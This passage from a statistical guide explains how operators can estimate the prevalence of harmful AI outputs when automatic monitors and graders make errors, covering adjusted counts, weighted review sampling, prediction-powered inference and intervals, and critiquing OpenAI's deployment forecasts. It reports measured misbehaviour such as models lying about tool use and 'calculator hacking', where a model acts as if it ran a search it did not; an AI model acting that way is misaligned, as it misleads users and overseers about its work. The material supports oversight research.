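They take h₀ as known and estimate both h₁ and the function π(z). In one of their examples, astronomers measuring the velocities of stars in a small nearby galaxy also pick up Milky Way stars that lie in front of it. A star near the galaxy's centre is more likely to belong to it, but in the model each population's velocities have the same distribution at every distance from the centre.

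This approach could interest a developer who has plenty of harmless examples and hardly any harmful ones. Without a covariate, knowing only h₀ gives only a lower bound on prevalence. Deb and colleagues prove that a covariate can make the prevalence identifiable, but only if the way prevalence varies is restricted. With two prompt types and no restrictions, the scores determine only the ratio of the two harm rates. Doubling both rates while moving h₁ halfway towards h₀ would produce exactly the same distribution of scores for each prompt type. Assuming that π(z) follows an S-shaped logistic curve in a continuous covariate can rule this out, because twice a logistic curve isn't logistic. The estimate then depends on the choice of curve, and that choice would be hard to check when harm is rare.

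These regressions are better suited to a single prompt type. For example, an operator could estimate the monitor's error rates on security questions separately, then use the regression ratio estimator to track the harm rate for those questions from day to day, as long as the error rates stay the same.

### Limiting the error rates with a constrained likelihood

Another approach when labels are few is to estimate the prevalence and both error rates together, while keeping the error rates within plausible limits. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this for language-model judges in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They use a small set of outputs with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with judge labels only. They choose the prevalence π, true-positive rate r and false-positive rate f that make the labels in both sets most probable. In the human-labelled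 set, for example, each harmful output that the judge flagged contributes log(πr) to the log-likelihood. In the larger set, each flagged output contributes log(f + π(r − f)).

With few human labels, an unrestricted fit can produce implausible error rates, so Shen and colleagues restrict r and f to 75% credible intervals computed from the same labels. These intervals narrow as labels accumulate. Restricting the fit this way adds a small bias but reduces noise.

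Knowing the error rates can greatly reduce the variance. For the running example's monitor, with 100 monitored outputs for every random human label, the unrestricted fit has a variance only about a fifth lower than simply counting the human labels, according to the formulas in Shen and colleagues. If the operator knew both error rates exactly, the variance would be 95% lower than with counting. But fixing the rates at wrong values causes a bias that more data won't remove. As with the adjusted count, errors in f matter far more than errors in r when harm is rare.

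A stratified version divides the outputs into groups, fits each group separately and averages the results by group size. Shen and colleagues tested both versions on real data against several alternatives, including prediction-powered inference:

| Task | Reduction in mean squared error, one group | Reduction, three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors by a toxic-comment classifier | up to about 9% | up to about 23% |
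| Unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B | about 9% | up to about 30% |

The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is useful, since it is roughly equivalent to having 40% more labels, but it is far below the 95% possible with perfect knowledge.

These results don't show that the method works when traffic changes. The human-labelled and judge-labelled outputs came from the same population, so the experiments tested how noisy the estimates were when the traffic had not changed. Shen and colleagues also sorted outputs into the three groups by the judge's confidence in its verdict, not by prompt type. Each group can therefore contain both ordinary chat and security questions, and its error rates would change if security questions became more common.

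The equations work for any grouping, so an operator could group by prompt type instead. It is an open question how much this would reduce noise when harm is rare. Shen and colleagues warn that the data determine the error rates only weakly when the human labels contain few examples of the rarer class. They also acknowledge that their theory covers fixed error rates, not intervals computed from the same labels used for the fit.

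### The bias from fitting one shared harm rate

An operator can measure the right error rates for every prompt type and still get the wrong prevalence, by assuming that one harm rate applies to all of them. It is an easy mistake, because the operator wants a single number and might estimate it by maximising

L(π) = Π [π h₁ₖ(s) + (1 − π) h₀ₖ(s)],

where the product runs over all outputs and k is each output's type. For example, an operator might calibrate the monitor on a balanced labelled set for each type and then run expectation-maximisation once over all the traffic.

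In the running example, this gives an estimate of about 0.054%, little more than a third of the true 0.145%. More traffic doesn't help.

The fit treats the two types as two measurements of the same quantity and relies mostly on the more precise one. With flags alone, the shared estimate is a weighted average of the types' separate harm rates. Each type's weight is proportional to

(share of traffic) × Jₖ² / (qₖ(1 − qₖ)),

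where qₖ is the flag rate that the fit predicts for that type. The weights come to about 491 for ordinary chat and 2 for security questions. Chat counts for so much because it has very few false alarms to obscure the harmful outputs. Security questions make up 10% of the traffic and produce 69% of the harmful outputs, but they get only 0.4% of the weight.

The estimate also hardly changes when the traffic changes. When security questions double, it rises from 0.054% to 0.059%, while the true prevalence rises from 0.145% to 0.240%.

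#### Why the likelihood is wrong

Each observation consists of a score and a prompt type, so the likelihood has to include the probability of both. As before, let aₖ be the share of harmful outputs that belong to type k, and bₖ the share of harmless ones. The full likelihood is

L(π) = Π [π aₖ h₁ₖ(s) + (1 − π) bₖ h₀ₖ(s)].

If aₖ equals bₖ for every type, each bracket has a common factor aₖ. That factor doesn't involve π, so dropping it doesn't change which π maximizes the formula, and the shorter formula is correct. Otherwise the two formulas are maximized at different values of π.

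The condition is the same as requiring equal harm rates. By Bayes' theorem, the harm rate in type k is

πₖ = π aₖ / (π aₖ + (1 − π) bₖ),

which equals π in every type only if aₖ always equals bₖ. In the running example, security questions make up 69% of harmful outputs and 9.9% of harmless ones.

#### The same error in particle physics

Physicists know the problem well from experiments that estimate the proportions of different kinds of event. Punzi's *Comments on Likelihood fits with variable resolution* illustrates it with two kinds, A and B. A detector measures one quantity for each event, and the measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 for A and on 1 for B. One-third of the events are type A. When every measurement had the same uncertainty, fits to simulated samples of 150 events gave an average estimate of 0.337 for A's share, close to the true value.

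Punzi then let the uncertainty vary from event to event and put each event's own uncertainty into the formula. The average estimate rose to 0.514 because the B events had larger uncertainties on average and the formula didn't account for that. Uncertainty has the same role here as prompt type in the running example, because it affects how well the measurement separates the classes and its distribution differs between them. The table shows this case and several others from Punzi's paper.

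| Uncertainty of A events | Uncertainty of B events | Estimated share of A, incomplete likelihood | Estimated share of A, full likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.514 | 0.335 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 0.579 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.645 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.374 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.330 | 0.332 |

The estimate is too high here and too low in the running example, but in both cases the bias arises because the most informative data dominate the fit. Here, those data are the precisely measured events, which are mostly of type A. In the running example, they come from ordinary chat, where harm is rare. In the fourth row, even a 10% difference in uncertainty makes the estimate 12% too high. In the last row, the ranges differ but have the same average, and the bias almost vanishes. Punzi concludes that the difference between the averages seems to matter most.

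The full likelihood also gave less noisy estimates. In the first row, their standard deviation was 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the incomplete version, because an event's uncertainty provides information about its type.

#### What to do when the mix within each class is unknown

The full likelihood requires the distribution of the extra variable within each class, which an analyst may not know. In his lecture notes *Practical Statistics for the LHC*, Cranmer (2015) calls the missing terms "Punzi factors" and warns that analysts can't build such models without knowing or assuming something about these factors.

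In *Bias-Free Estimation in Multicomponent Maximum Likelihood Fits with Component-Dependent Templates*, Catastini and Punzi estimate the missing distributions as part of the fit. They simulated a mixture of particles (50% pions, 35% kaons and 15% protons) that a detector can tell apart by how much energy they lose. How well the detector separates them depends strongly on their momentum, and the pions had a lower average momentum than the others. In thirty samples of 10,000 particles each, ignoring this difference caused a bias much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Including the true momentum distributions removed the bias.

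They then treated those distributions as unknown, described each one by a flexible curve with seven terms, and estimated the coefficients in the fit. The bias again disappeared, with no significant loss of precision. It also disappeared in a harder version with a second unknown distribution, even though the fitted curves for that one were only approximate. The fit still required knowing how the detector responds to each particle at each momentum. The equivalent for a monitor is knowing the error rates within each prompt type, so this remedy doesn't help when those rates have changed.

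Estimating the missing distributions afresh is safer than copying them from old labels. Suppose an operator uses the full likelihood with last month's aₖ and bₖ, but security questions have since doubled. The estimate is then about 0.75%, while the true rate is 0.240%. Security questions were far more common among harmful outputs than among harmless ones last month, so the increase in security questions by itself raises the estimate.

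If the fit estimates aₖ and bₖ from current traffic, the error goes away, and the method is the type-by-type estimate in another form. With K types, both methods have 2K − 1 unknowns. The full likelihood has one prevalence, K − 1 free shares among harmful outputs and K − 1 among harmless ones, while the type-by-type method has K harm rates and K − 1 free traffic shares. Either set determines the other, so both methods give the same prevalence if they use the same error rates and no negative estimates need clipping.

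## Spending human review and stating the uncertainty

If the monitor's errors change within a prompt type, splitting the traffic by type doesn't help, but fresh human labels do. They require no assumption about the monitor as long as the operator knows each output's chance of selection for review. But in the running example, a random sample needs about 17,000 labels to bring the standard error down to a fifth of the prevalence, or about 50,000 for ordinary chat alone.

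An operator can use far fewer labels by reviewing flagged and high-scoring outputs much more often than the rest and weighting the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

### Reviewing the flags

The adjusted count needs the false-positive rate, which is expensive to measure. In ordinary chat this rate is 0.001, and measuring it with a standard error of 20% of its value takes about 25,000 labelled harmless outputs:

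(1 − 0.001) / (0.001 × 0.2²) ≈ 25,000.

Estimating the false-positive rate to within 20% isn't good enough, because a 20% error changes the estimated harm rate for chat by 44%. Reducing the error in the harm rate to 20% would take about 123,000 labels.

Precision is much easier to measure. About 31% of chat flags are correct, so a standard error of 20% takes only 56 labelled flags:

(1 − 0.31) / (0.31 × 0.2²) ≈ 56.

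Precision leads to the prevalence because there are two ways to write the share of outputs that are both harmful and flagged. It equals the flag rate times precision, and it also equals the prevalence times the true-positive rate. Therefore

prevalence = flag rate × precision / true-positive rate.

For ordinary chat, this gives 0.145% × 0.31 / 0.90 = 0.05%. The calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate, so an operator who reviews a random sample of current flags needs old labels only for the true-positive rate. The table compares this approach with the adjusted count, using pooled error rates and assuming enough labels to ignore sampling error.

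| Change since the old labels | True prevalence | Adjusted count | Fresh precision, old true-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.145% | 0.145% | 0.145% |
| Security questions double | 0.240% | 0.583% | 0.236% |
| Harm rate triples within both types | 0.435% | 0.429% | 0.435% |
| False-positive rate on security questions rises to 4% | 0.145% | 0.265% | 0.145% |
| Monitor misses half of the harm it used to catch | 0.145% | 0.072% | 0.073% |

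Reviewing 300 flags a month would measure the overall precision with a standard error of about 10% of its value. This would take little effort and protect against a change in the false-positive rate.

The last row shows a case it doesn't protect against, where users find phrasings that the monitor fails to recognise. Flagged harm then falls, and the estimate falls with it. Reviewing more flagged outputs can't reveal this, because the missed outputs were never flagged. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a guide to reporting studies of diagnostic tests, describes the same problem in medicine. Doctors often don't investigate people who test negative, so the cases among them stay unknown and the estimated prevalence is too low.

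Finding missed harm by random sampling is very slow. In ordinary chat, about one unflagged output in 20,000 is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, and measuring the rate with a standard error of 20% of its value would take about 500,000 labels. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) similarly found that, for classifiers in general, random sampling can work well for measuring accuracy but becomes impractical for measuring the true-positive rate when positives are rare.

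The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) interpret accuracy as precision and recall (the true-positive rate), and warn that estimating recall from labels on randomly sampled posts can be extremely expensive. In their simulations, dividing posts into groups with a trained classifier and sampling from each group made the estimate much more efficient.

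### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

Suppose that the operator reviews each flagged output with a probability of 10% and each unflagged output with a probability of 0.1%. Every harmful output found among the flags then counts as 10, and every one found among the unflagged outputs counts as 1,000. The general formula is

prevalence estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / dᵢ,

where N is the number of outputs in the traffic, dᵢ is output i's chance of review, and yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the reviewed outputs. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

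The estimate is right on average because a harmful output enters the sample with probability dᵢ and then counts as 1/dᵢ, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. A poor monitor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided that every output has some chance of review.

For a million outputs, this design takes about 1,500 labels. On average, reviewers find 120.5 harmful outputs among those flagged, which count as 1,205, and 0.245 among the rest, which count as 245, giving the correct total of 1,450. The standard error is about 0.051 percentage points, compared with 0.098 for 1,500 labels on randomly chosen outputs. Most of this error comes from the unflagged outputs. About 78% of audits would find no harmful outputs in that group, and each one found would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate.

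### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi and colleagues use this method every day at Pinterest, giving each item a sampling weight of

views^ν × (score^γ + ε),

and an item's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the total. The score comes from existing safety models. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items a chance of selection, and ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the sample. In production both are 1. The estimate is the weighted number of views that went to violating items, divided by the weighted number of all views. A single sample also supports separate estimates by country, by the age of the content and so on. An operator could use one sample in the same way for every prompt type.

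With the number of labels fixed, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Dobi and colleagues keep the absolute figures confidential, but they published a simulation in which 0.5% of items broke the rules and the sample size was 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with tiny selection probabilities had weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

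When the scores got worse in the simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by 27% after a moderate decline and by 63% after a severe one. The same decline would have biased the adjusted count if it used old error rates.

#### Effective sample size

To detect weights that vary too much, Dobi and colleagues report an effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

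where wᵢ is the number of views that sampled item i represents. If all the weights are equal, this is the actual sample size. It measures only how uneven the weights are, and ignores the benefit of finding more harmful outputs. In the design with 10% and 0.1% review, the effective sample size is about 1,000 for 1,500 labels, yet the estimate is as precise as one from about 5,700 random labels. The effective sample size also barely changed when the scores declined in Pinterest's simulation, so Dobi and colleagues monitor the number of violations found as well.

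#### When the labels have errors too

Pinterest's daily labels come from a language model, and people check a random sample of them. Weighting corrects for how items were selected but not for wrong labels. If 0.1% of items were violations and the labeller wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about half of the measured violations would be false positives.

Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the labeller's error rates. They apply the adjusted count when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 76% of the flag rate, so the rule requires a correction. The rule is harder to apply when the labeller is accurate. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the limit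 is a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and confirming that the labeller is below it takes about 30,000 harmless items.

They also warn that a labeller's errors may be correlated with the sampling weights, because high-risk items are often harder to judge. Suppose a language model wrongly labels 5% of harmless flagged outputs as harmful, but only 0.01% of harmless unflagged ones. A validation set with equal numbers of each would give a false-positive rate of 2.5%, whereas the rate across all harmless traffic is only 0.029%. Pinterest avoids this mistake by drawing the items for human checking from the same weighted sample and applying the same weights when estimating error rates.

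### Dividing the labels between score bands

A simpler design divides the traffic into bands by score, samples at random within each band, and averages the bands' harmful shares, weighted by each band's share of traffic. The table shows how much it matters how the labels are divided among the bands. It is based on another hypothetical assumption added to the running example, that the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged outputs contain 80% of the missed harm.

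| Division of 10,000 labels | Flagged | Top 1% of unflagged | Other unflagged | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | about 51 | about 99 | about 9,850 | 0.038 |
| In proportion to traffic | 51 | 99 | 9,850 | 0.034 |
| Best division between flagged and unflagged | 1,215 | about 88 | about 8,697 | 0.018 |
| Best division between all three bands | 2,059 | 1,318 | 6,623 | 0.010 |

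A random sample would need about 13 times as many labels to match the last row.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands. They tested it on human preferences between model answers and on whether cited evidence supported an answer. With ten bands, correcting the human averages with the scores reduced the mean squared error by at most a further 1% to 5% in their main tests, because the bands had already used most of the information in the scores. Their advice doesn't carry over well to rare harm, because only half a percent of the labels would go to flagged cases under proportional sampling.

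Liu and colleagues found that unequal sampling could increase the error when the scores in some bands were confident but human judgments still varied, because those bands then got too few labels. The best division of labels among bands also depends on harm rates that the operator doesn't know in advance. A small pilot can estimate them, but when Liu and colleagues reused the pilot labels in the final estimate, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Guessing the harm rates in advance is safer, because a bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

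Another option is to combine bands with unequal selection probabilities inside each band. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, did this to estimate how often a deployed classifier makes mistakes. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of about 1%, the combined method with 100 labels had a mean squared error about nine times lower than random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, unequal probabilities alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but adding bands made the method 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, unequal probabilities alone did better than the combination.

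### Prediction-powered inference

An operator who already has a random set of fresh labels can still use the monitor to make the estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference does this with the difference estimator described earlier:

prevalence estimate = flag rate − average of (flag − label),

where a flag and a harmful label each count as 1. The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the monitor makes, because the labelled sample measures their average effect directly.

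When harm is rare, however, the basic version can be worse than ignoring the monitor. The following standard errors come from the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues, applied to the running example with 10,000 random labels and unlimited monitored traffic:

| Method | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Adjusted count | 0.077 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.064 |
| Human labels alone | 0.038 |
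| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.034 |

The basic version counts each flag as a whole harmful output and then subtracts the false alarms, whose number varies from sample to sample. The tuned version, PPI++, first multiplies the flags by a factor λ. With unlimited traffic, the best λ is 0.237 here, which is the precision minus the harmful share of unflagged outputs. The basic version beats human labels alone only if the best λ is above 0.5, which roughly means that most flags are correct.

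The tuned version has the same standard error as proportional sampling from flagged and unflagged outputs, because both use only the flag. In the running example, choosing which outputs to label therefore improves the estimate much more than choosing how to combine labels from a random sample.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with prevalences from 10% to 90%, and on human votes between pairs of chatbots. In the second test, they labelled 10% of the votes and used two language models as judges. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for tuned prediction-powered inference, 35 to 44 for the basic version, and 76 to 96 for the adjusted count, which is almost useless for a win rate. Lee and colleagues found that none of their seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for the adjusted count to beat the same number of human labels used alone. In the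 running example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.39% to about 0.08% for the adjusted count to beat human labels alone.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies prediction-powered inference to samples from separate groups and combines the results. The groups could be prompt types, score bands or both. The intervals are valid without any assumption about the automatic labeller.

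Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are a random sample of the traffic they want to measure, and leave changes in traffic to future work. An operator who uses prediction-powered inference every month therefore needs new labels every month. With the adjusted count, the operator can reuse old labels as long as the monitor's error rates haven't changed. Reviewing current flags and reusing the old true-positive rate is a reasonable compromise when the budget is a few hundred labels.

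### Mistakes by human reviewers

A few labelling errors can undo the benefit of a good sampling design. In the three-band design, each harmful label among the 6,623 low-scoring outputs adds about 0.015 percentage points to the estimate. If reviewers wrongly labelled one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, or two-thirds of the true prevalence. The operator can prevent most of these errors by having other reviewers check every harmful label in that band, since there should be very few.

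Errors at that rate are plausible. Dobi and colleagues compared a single trained reviewer with the majority vote of three, using expert labels as the truth. The majority's false-positive rate was lower by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in the other, so a single reviewer's rate must have been at least that high on those test sets.

Reviewers also miss harmful items, especially when they seldom see any. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes this effect and reports a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. The experiment kept positives at 20% of the unlabelled cases and varied their share among the cases with known answers that the platform used for feedback. The paper recommends adjusting that share, asking reviewers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and recalibrating the probabilities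 afterwards. An operator could similarly mix known harmful outputs into the review queue and exclude them from the estimate.

### Confidence intervals

The adjusted count has three sources of sampling error: the monitored traffic, the labelled harmful outputs and the labelled harmless ones. If there are n, m₁ and m₀ of these respectively, its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + π² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / J².

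In the running example with a million monitored outputs, 500 labelled harmful outputs and 10,000 labelled harmless ones, the standard error is 0.076 percentage points. The harmless labels account for almost 99% of the variance, so cutting the harmful labels from 500 to 50 would hardly change the interval.

Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing labels between the harmful and harmless classes. The rule uses the flag rate in place of the prevalence, which gives about 30 harmless labels for each harmful one, while minimising the variance formula directly gives about 114. With 10,000 labels in total, using their rule raises the variance by less than 2% above the minimum, whereas an equal split would nearly double it.

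#### The Lang–Reiczigel adjustment

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it fails badly when there are few false alarms. Suppose the operator has only 1,000 labelled harmless outputs and the monitor flagged none of them, which happens 2% of the time. The formula then puts the false-positive rate at exactly zero with no uncertainty. The resulting interval for prevalence runs from 0.58% to 0.64%, but the true prevalence is 0.145%.

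Lang and Reiczigel proposed a simple adjustment, which Lee and colleagues apply to language-model judges. The adjustment adds one imaginary flagged output and one imaginary unflagged output to each labelled class, and about two of each to the traffic. It then recalculates the estimate and variance, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. For the sample with no false alarms, the adjusted interval runs from 0.26% to 0.73%, which still misses the true value but is far less misleading. Over all possible samples of 1,000 harmless outputs, the usual interval contains the true prevalence about 90% of the time and the adjusted one about 97%.

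In the simulations by Flor and colleagues, all the traditional intervals contained the true prevalence less often than they should have. Most assumed that the error rates of the diagnostic test, which corresponds to the monitor here, were known exactly. The Lang–Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals both performed as intended, and the Bayesian one was very slightly shorter.

#### The bootstrap by prompt type

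For estimates with no convenient variance formula, an operator can use the bootstrap, which measures sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, resampled the labelled positives, the labelled negatives and the unlabelled data separately, recalculated the prevalence each time and took the interval from the spread of 999 estimates. An operator with several prompt types can do this as follows:

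1. Draw a new sample of all the traffic, with replacement, and recalculate each type's flag rate and traffic share.
2. Within each type, draw new samples of the labelled harmful and labelled harmless outputs, with replacement, and recalculate the error rates.
3. Calculate the type-by-type estimate, keeping any negative harm rates.
4. Repeat many times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

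Resampling the labelled data is essential because Tasche found that some standard methods don't account for the uncertainty in it. In his simulations, the adjusted count gave the longest intervals, while those from maximum likelihood and the probabilistic adjusted count were consistently among the shortest. Histogram matching also gave short intervals, but they were sometimes unreliable. In a hard case with a weak classifier, 100 labelled items and a prevalence of 5%, its nominal 90% intervals with eight bins contained the test sample's true share of positives only 62% of the time.

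#### When the count is zero

A bootstrap resample can't contain an event that isn't in the data. If the monitor flagged none of 500 labelled harmless chat outputs, it flags none in any resample either, so the false-positive rate appears to be exactly zero.

In that case, the operator should use an upper bound. If an event didn't occur in n random trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 500 outputs, the bound on the false-positive rate is 0.6%, which is higher than chat's flag rate of 0.145%. All of the chat flags could therefore be false, and the sample can't rule out a harm rate of zero.

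The same bound applies to missed harm. In the three-band design, there is a 72% chance that reviewers find no harm among the 6,623 low-scoring outputs they check. The estimate for that band is then zero, although harmful outputs in it could make up as much as 0.045% of all outputs. This upper bound is nine times the true figure of 0.005%, but the labels would not be enough to support a claim that the band contains no missed harm.

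### A range for the assumptions

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for changes in the monitor's error rates since labelling. An operator who reuses old error rates should therefore also report how the estimate varies over a plausible range of rates.

In the running example, the type-by-type estimate varies as follows:

| Assumption varied | Range assumed | Prevalence estimate |
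| --- | --- | --- |
| False-positive rate, ordinary chat | 0.08% to 0.12% | 0.165% to 0.125% |
| False-positive rate, security questions | 2.5% to 3.5% | 0.209% to 0.080% |
| True-positive rate, both types | 70% to 95% | 0.173% to 0.126% |
| All of these | the combinations giving the highest and lowest estimates | 0.272% to 0.053% |

The ranges should come from evidence about how much error rates really change, such as differences between earlier months, languages or versions of the model. A confidence interval from one old labelled set is too narrow for this purpose, since it reflects only the size of that set. (The ranges that Shen and colleagues use do come from the labelled set, but their purpose is to make a single estimate less noisy.)

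To include sampling error as well, the operator can calculate a confidence interval for each combination of error rates and report the lowest and highest limits. Reporting the error rate at which a conclusion would fail also helps, because an auditor can then concentrate on checking that rate. For example, a developer's claim that prevalence is below 0.2% holds only if the false-positive rate on security questions is above about 2.6%, with the other rates unchanged.

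Fresh labels greatly narrow the range. If the operator measures the precision of current flags, the estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rates, and only the true-positive rate remains uncertain. Harmful flagged outputs make up 0.1205% of traffic, so a true-positive rate between 70% and 95% gives a prevalence between 0.127% and 0.172%, before accounting for sampling error.

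## How published rates for deployed models treat monitor error

Most published rates of misbehaviour by deployed models are flag rates from an automatic grader. Publishers often warn that the grader can be wrong, but they seldom measure its error rates on the same traffic or correct for them. Some of these rates are still useful, mostly for detecting large changes and setting upper limits.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

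Before OpenAI released a new model, Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would misbehave. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Graders labelled these answers, and the share flagged for a behaviour was the forecast. After the release, the same graders labelled a sample of the new model's answers to users.

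The study used about 1.3 million conversations, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories, 11 of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools. The grader in every category was GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed prompt.

Over 60 combinations of category and model, the forecasts and the production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 turns:

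| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others under every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the 20 published forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives 0.87. Williams and colleagues also tested this naive forecast, and the simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. The simulation was more useful where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error in eight of those 11 categories.

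#### The miss on calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The production rate was 21 times the forecast.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on prompts from its own production traffic. The model and the source of the prompts were the same as in production, so any gap between the simulated and production rates must come from the simulator. To measure the effect of changed prompts, they then compared two simulator runs of GPT-5.4, one on prompts from its own traffic and one on prompts from GPT-5.2's. The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the sampling software used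 for simulation and for production, which they have since fixed.

A constant false-positive rate can't explain why the flag rate was 1.7 per 100,000 in the simulation but 35.2 per 100,000 in production. Sampling error aside, the grader's false-positive rate in the simulation was no higher than its flag rate there. If the false-positive rate was the same in production, at least 33.5 of the 35.2 flags per 100,000 were correct. Either the model behaved differently in the simulator, or the grader made different mistakes on simulated conversations. Splitting the error into two sources doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

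The 2.5-fold figure is more relevant to an operator worried about changing prompts, but it mixes real changes in behaviour with changes in the grader's errors. In the running example, doubling the security questions raises the flag rate by a factor of 1.7, and the 2.5-fold figure could easily include a shift of that size.

Weekly figures have the same ambiguity. In a typical category, the measured rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks. The published rates don't show how much of the variation came from changes in what users asked, or how much of that part was false alarms.

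### Why agreement doesn't validate the graders

Williams and colleagues state that their rates come from fixed procedures that "have been validated but may be imperfect". They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The paper doesn't give the graders' true-positive or false-positive rates, or correct its results for grader error.

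A grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers would add 10 flags per 100,000 turns, which is most of the rate measured for GPT-5.4 on violence (13.7 per 100,000) or on sexual content involving minors (12.3).

Comparing the forecast with the outcome can't reveal such an error, because the same grader produced both numbers. The grader's mistakes can also make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a grader catches 80% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 20 turns in 100,000. If the new model misbehaves 5 times per 100,000 turns in the simulation and 20 times in production, the grader raises about 24 flags in the simulation and 36 in production. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of 1.5 when it is off by a factor of four.

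Even the successful forecast for lying about tools has this problem. The simulation predicted that the rate would triple, and it did. But GPT-5.4 wrote the answers behind both the forecast and the outcome, so if its way of describing tool use confused the grader, both would have risen without any more lying. An increase of 0.14 percentage points in the grader's false-positive rate would be enough to produce the tripling. A real increase in lying seems at least as likely, and reading a hundred flagged answers from each model would probably show which explanation is right.

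*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has the same limitation. It estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. The estimates match those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But both methods use an automatic judge to decide which answers are harmful, so the match doesn't show whether the judge is accurate.

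Repeated sampling also multiplies false alarms. The paper reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of 313 harmful requests when sampled 10,000 times on each. With that many samples, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. The paper's judge probably has a lower false-positive rate on some models, since it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, its false-positive rate on Olmo's answers was at most about 0.002%. We don't know whether the rate was equally low on Llama's answers.

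### Replacing private traffic with public chats

Outside auditors can't sample OpenAI's traffic, so OpenAI also tried its method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations, used GPT-5 Thinking to grade the answers in 19 categories, and compared the results with production rates.

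The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. In a similar test with three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production conversations.

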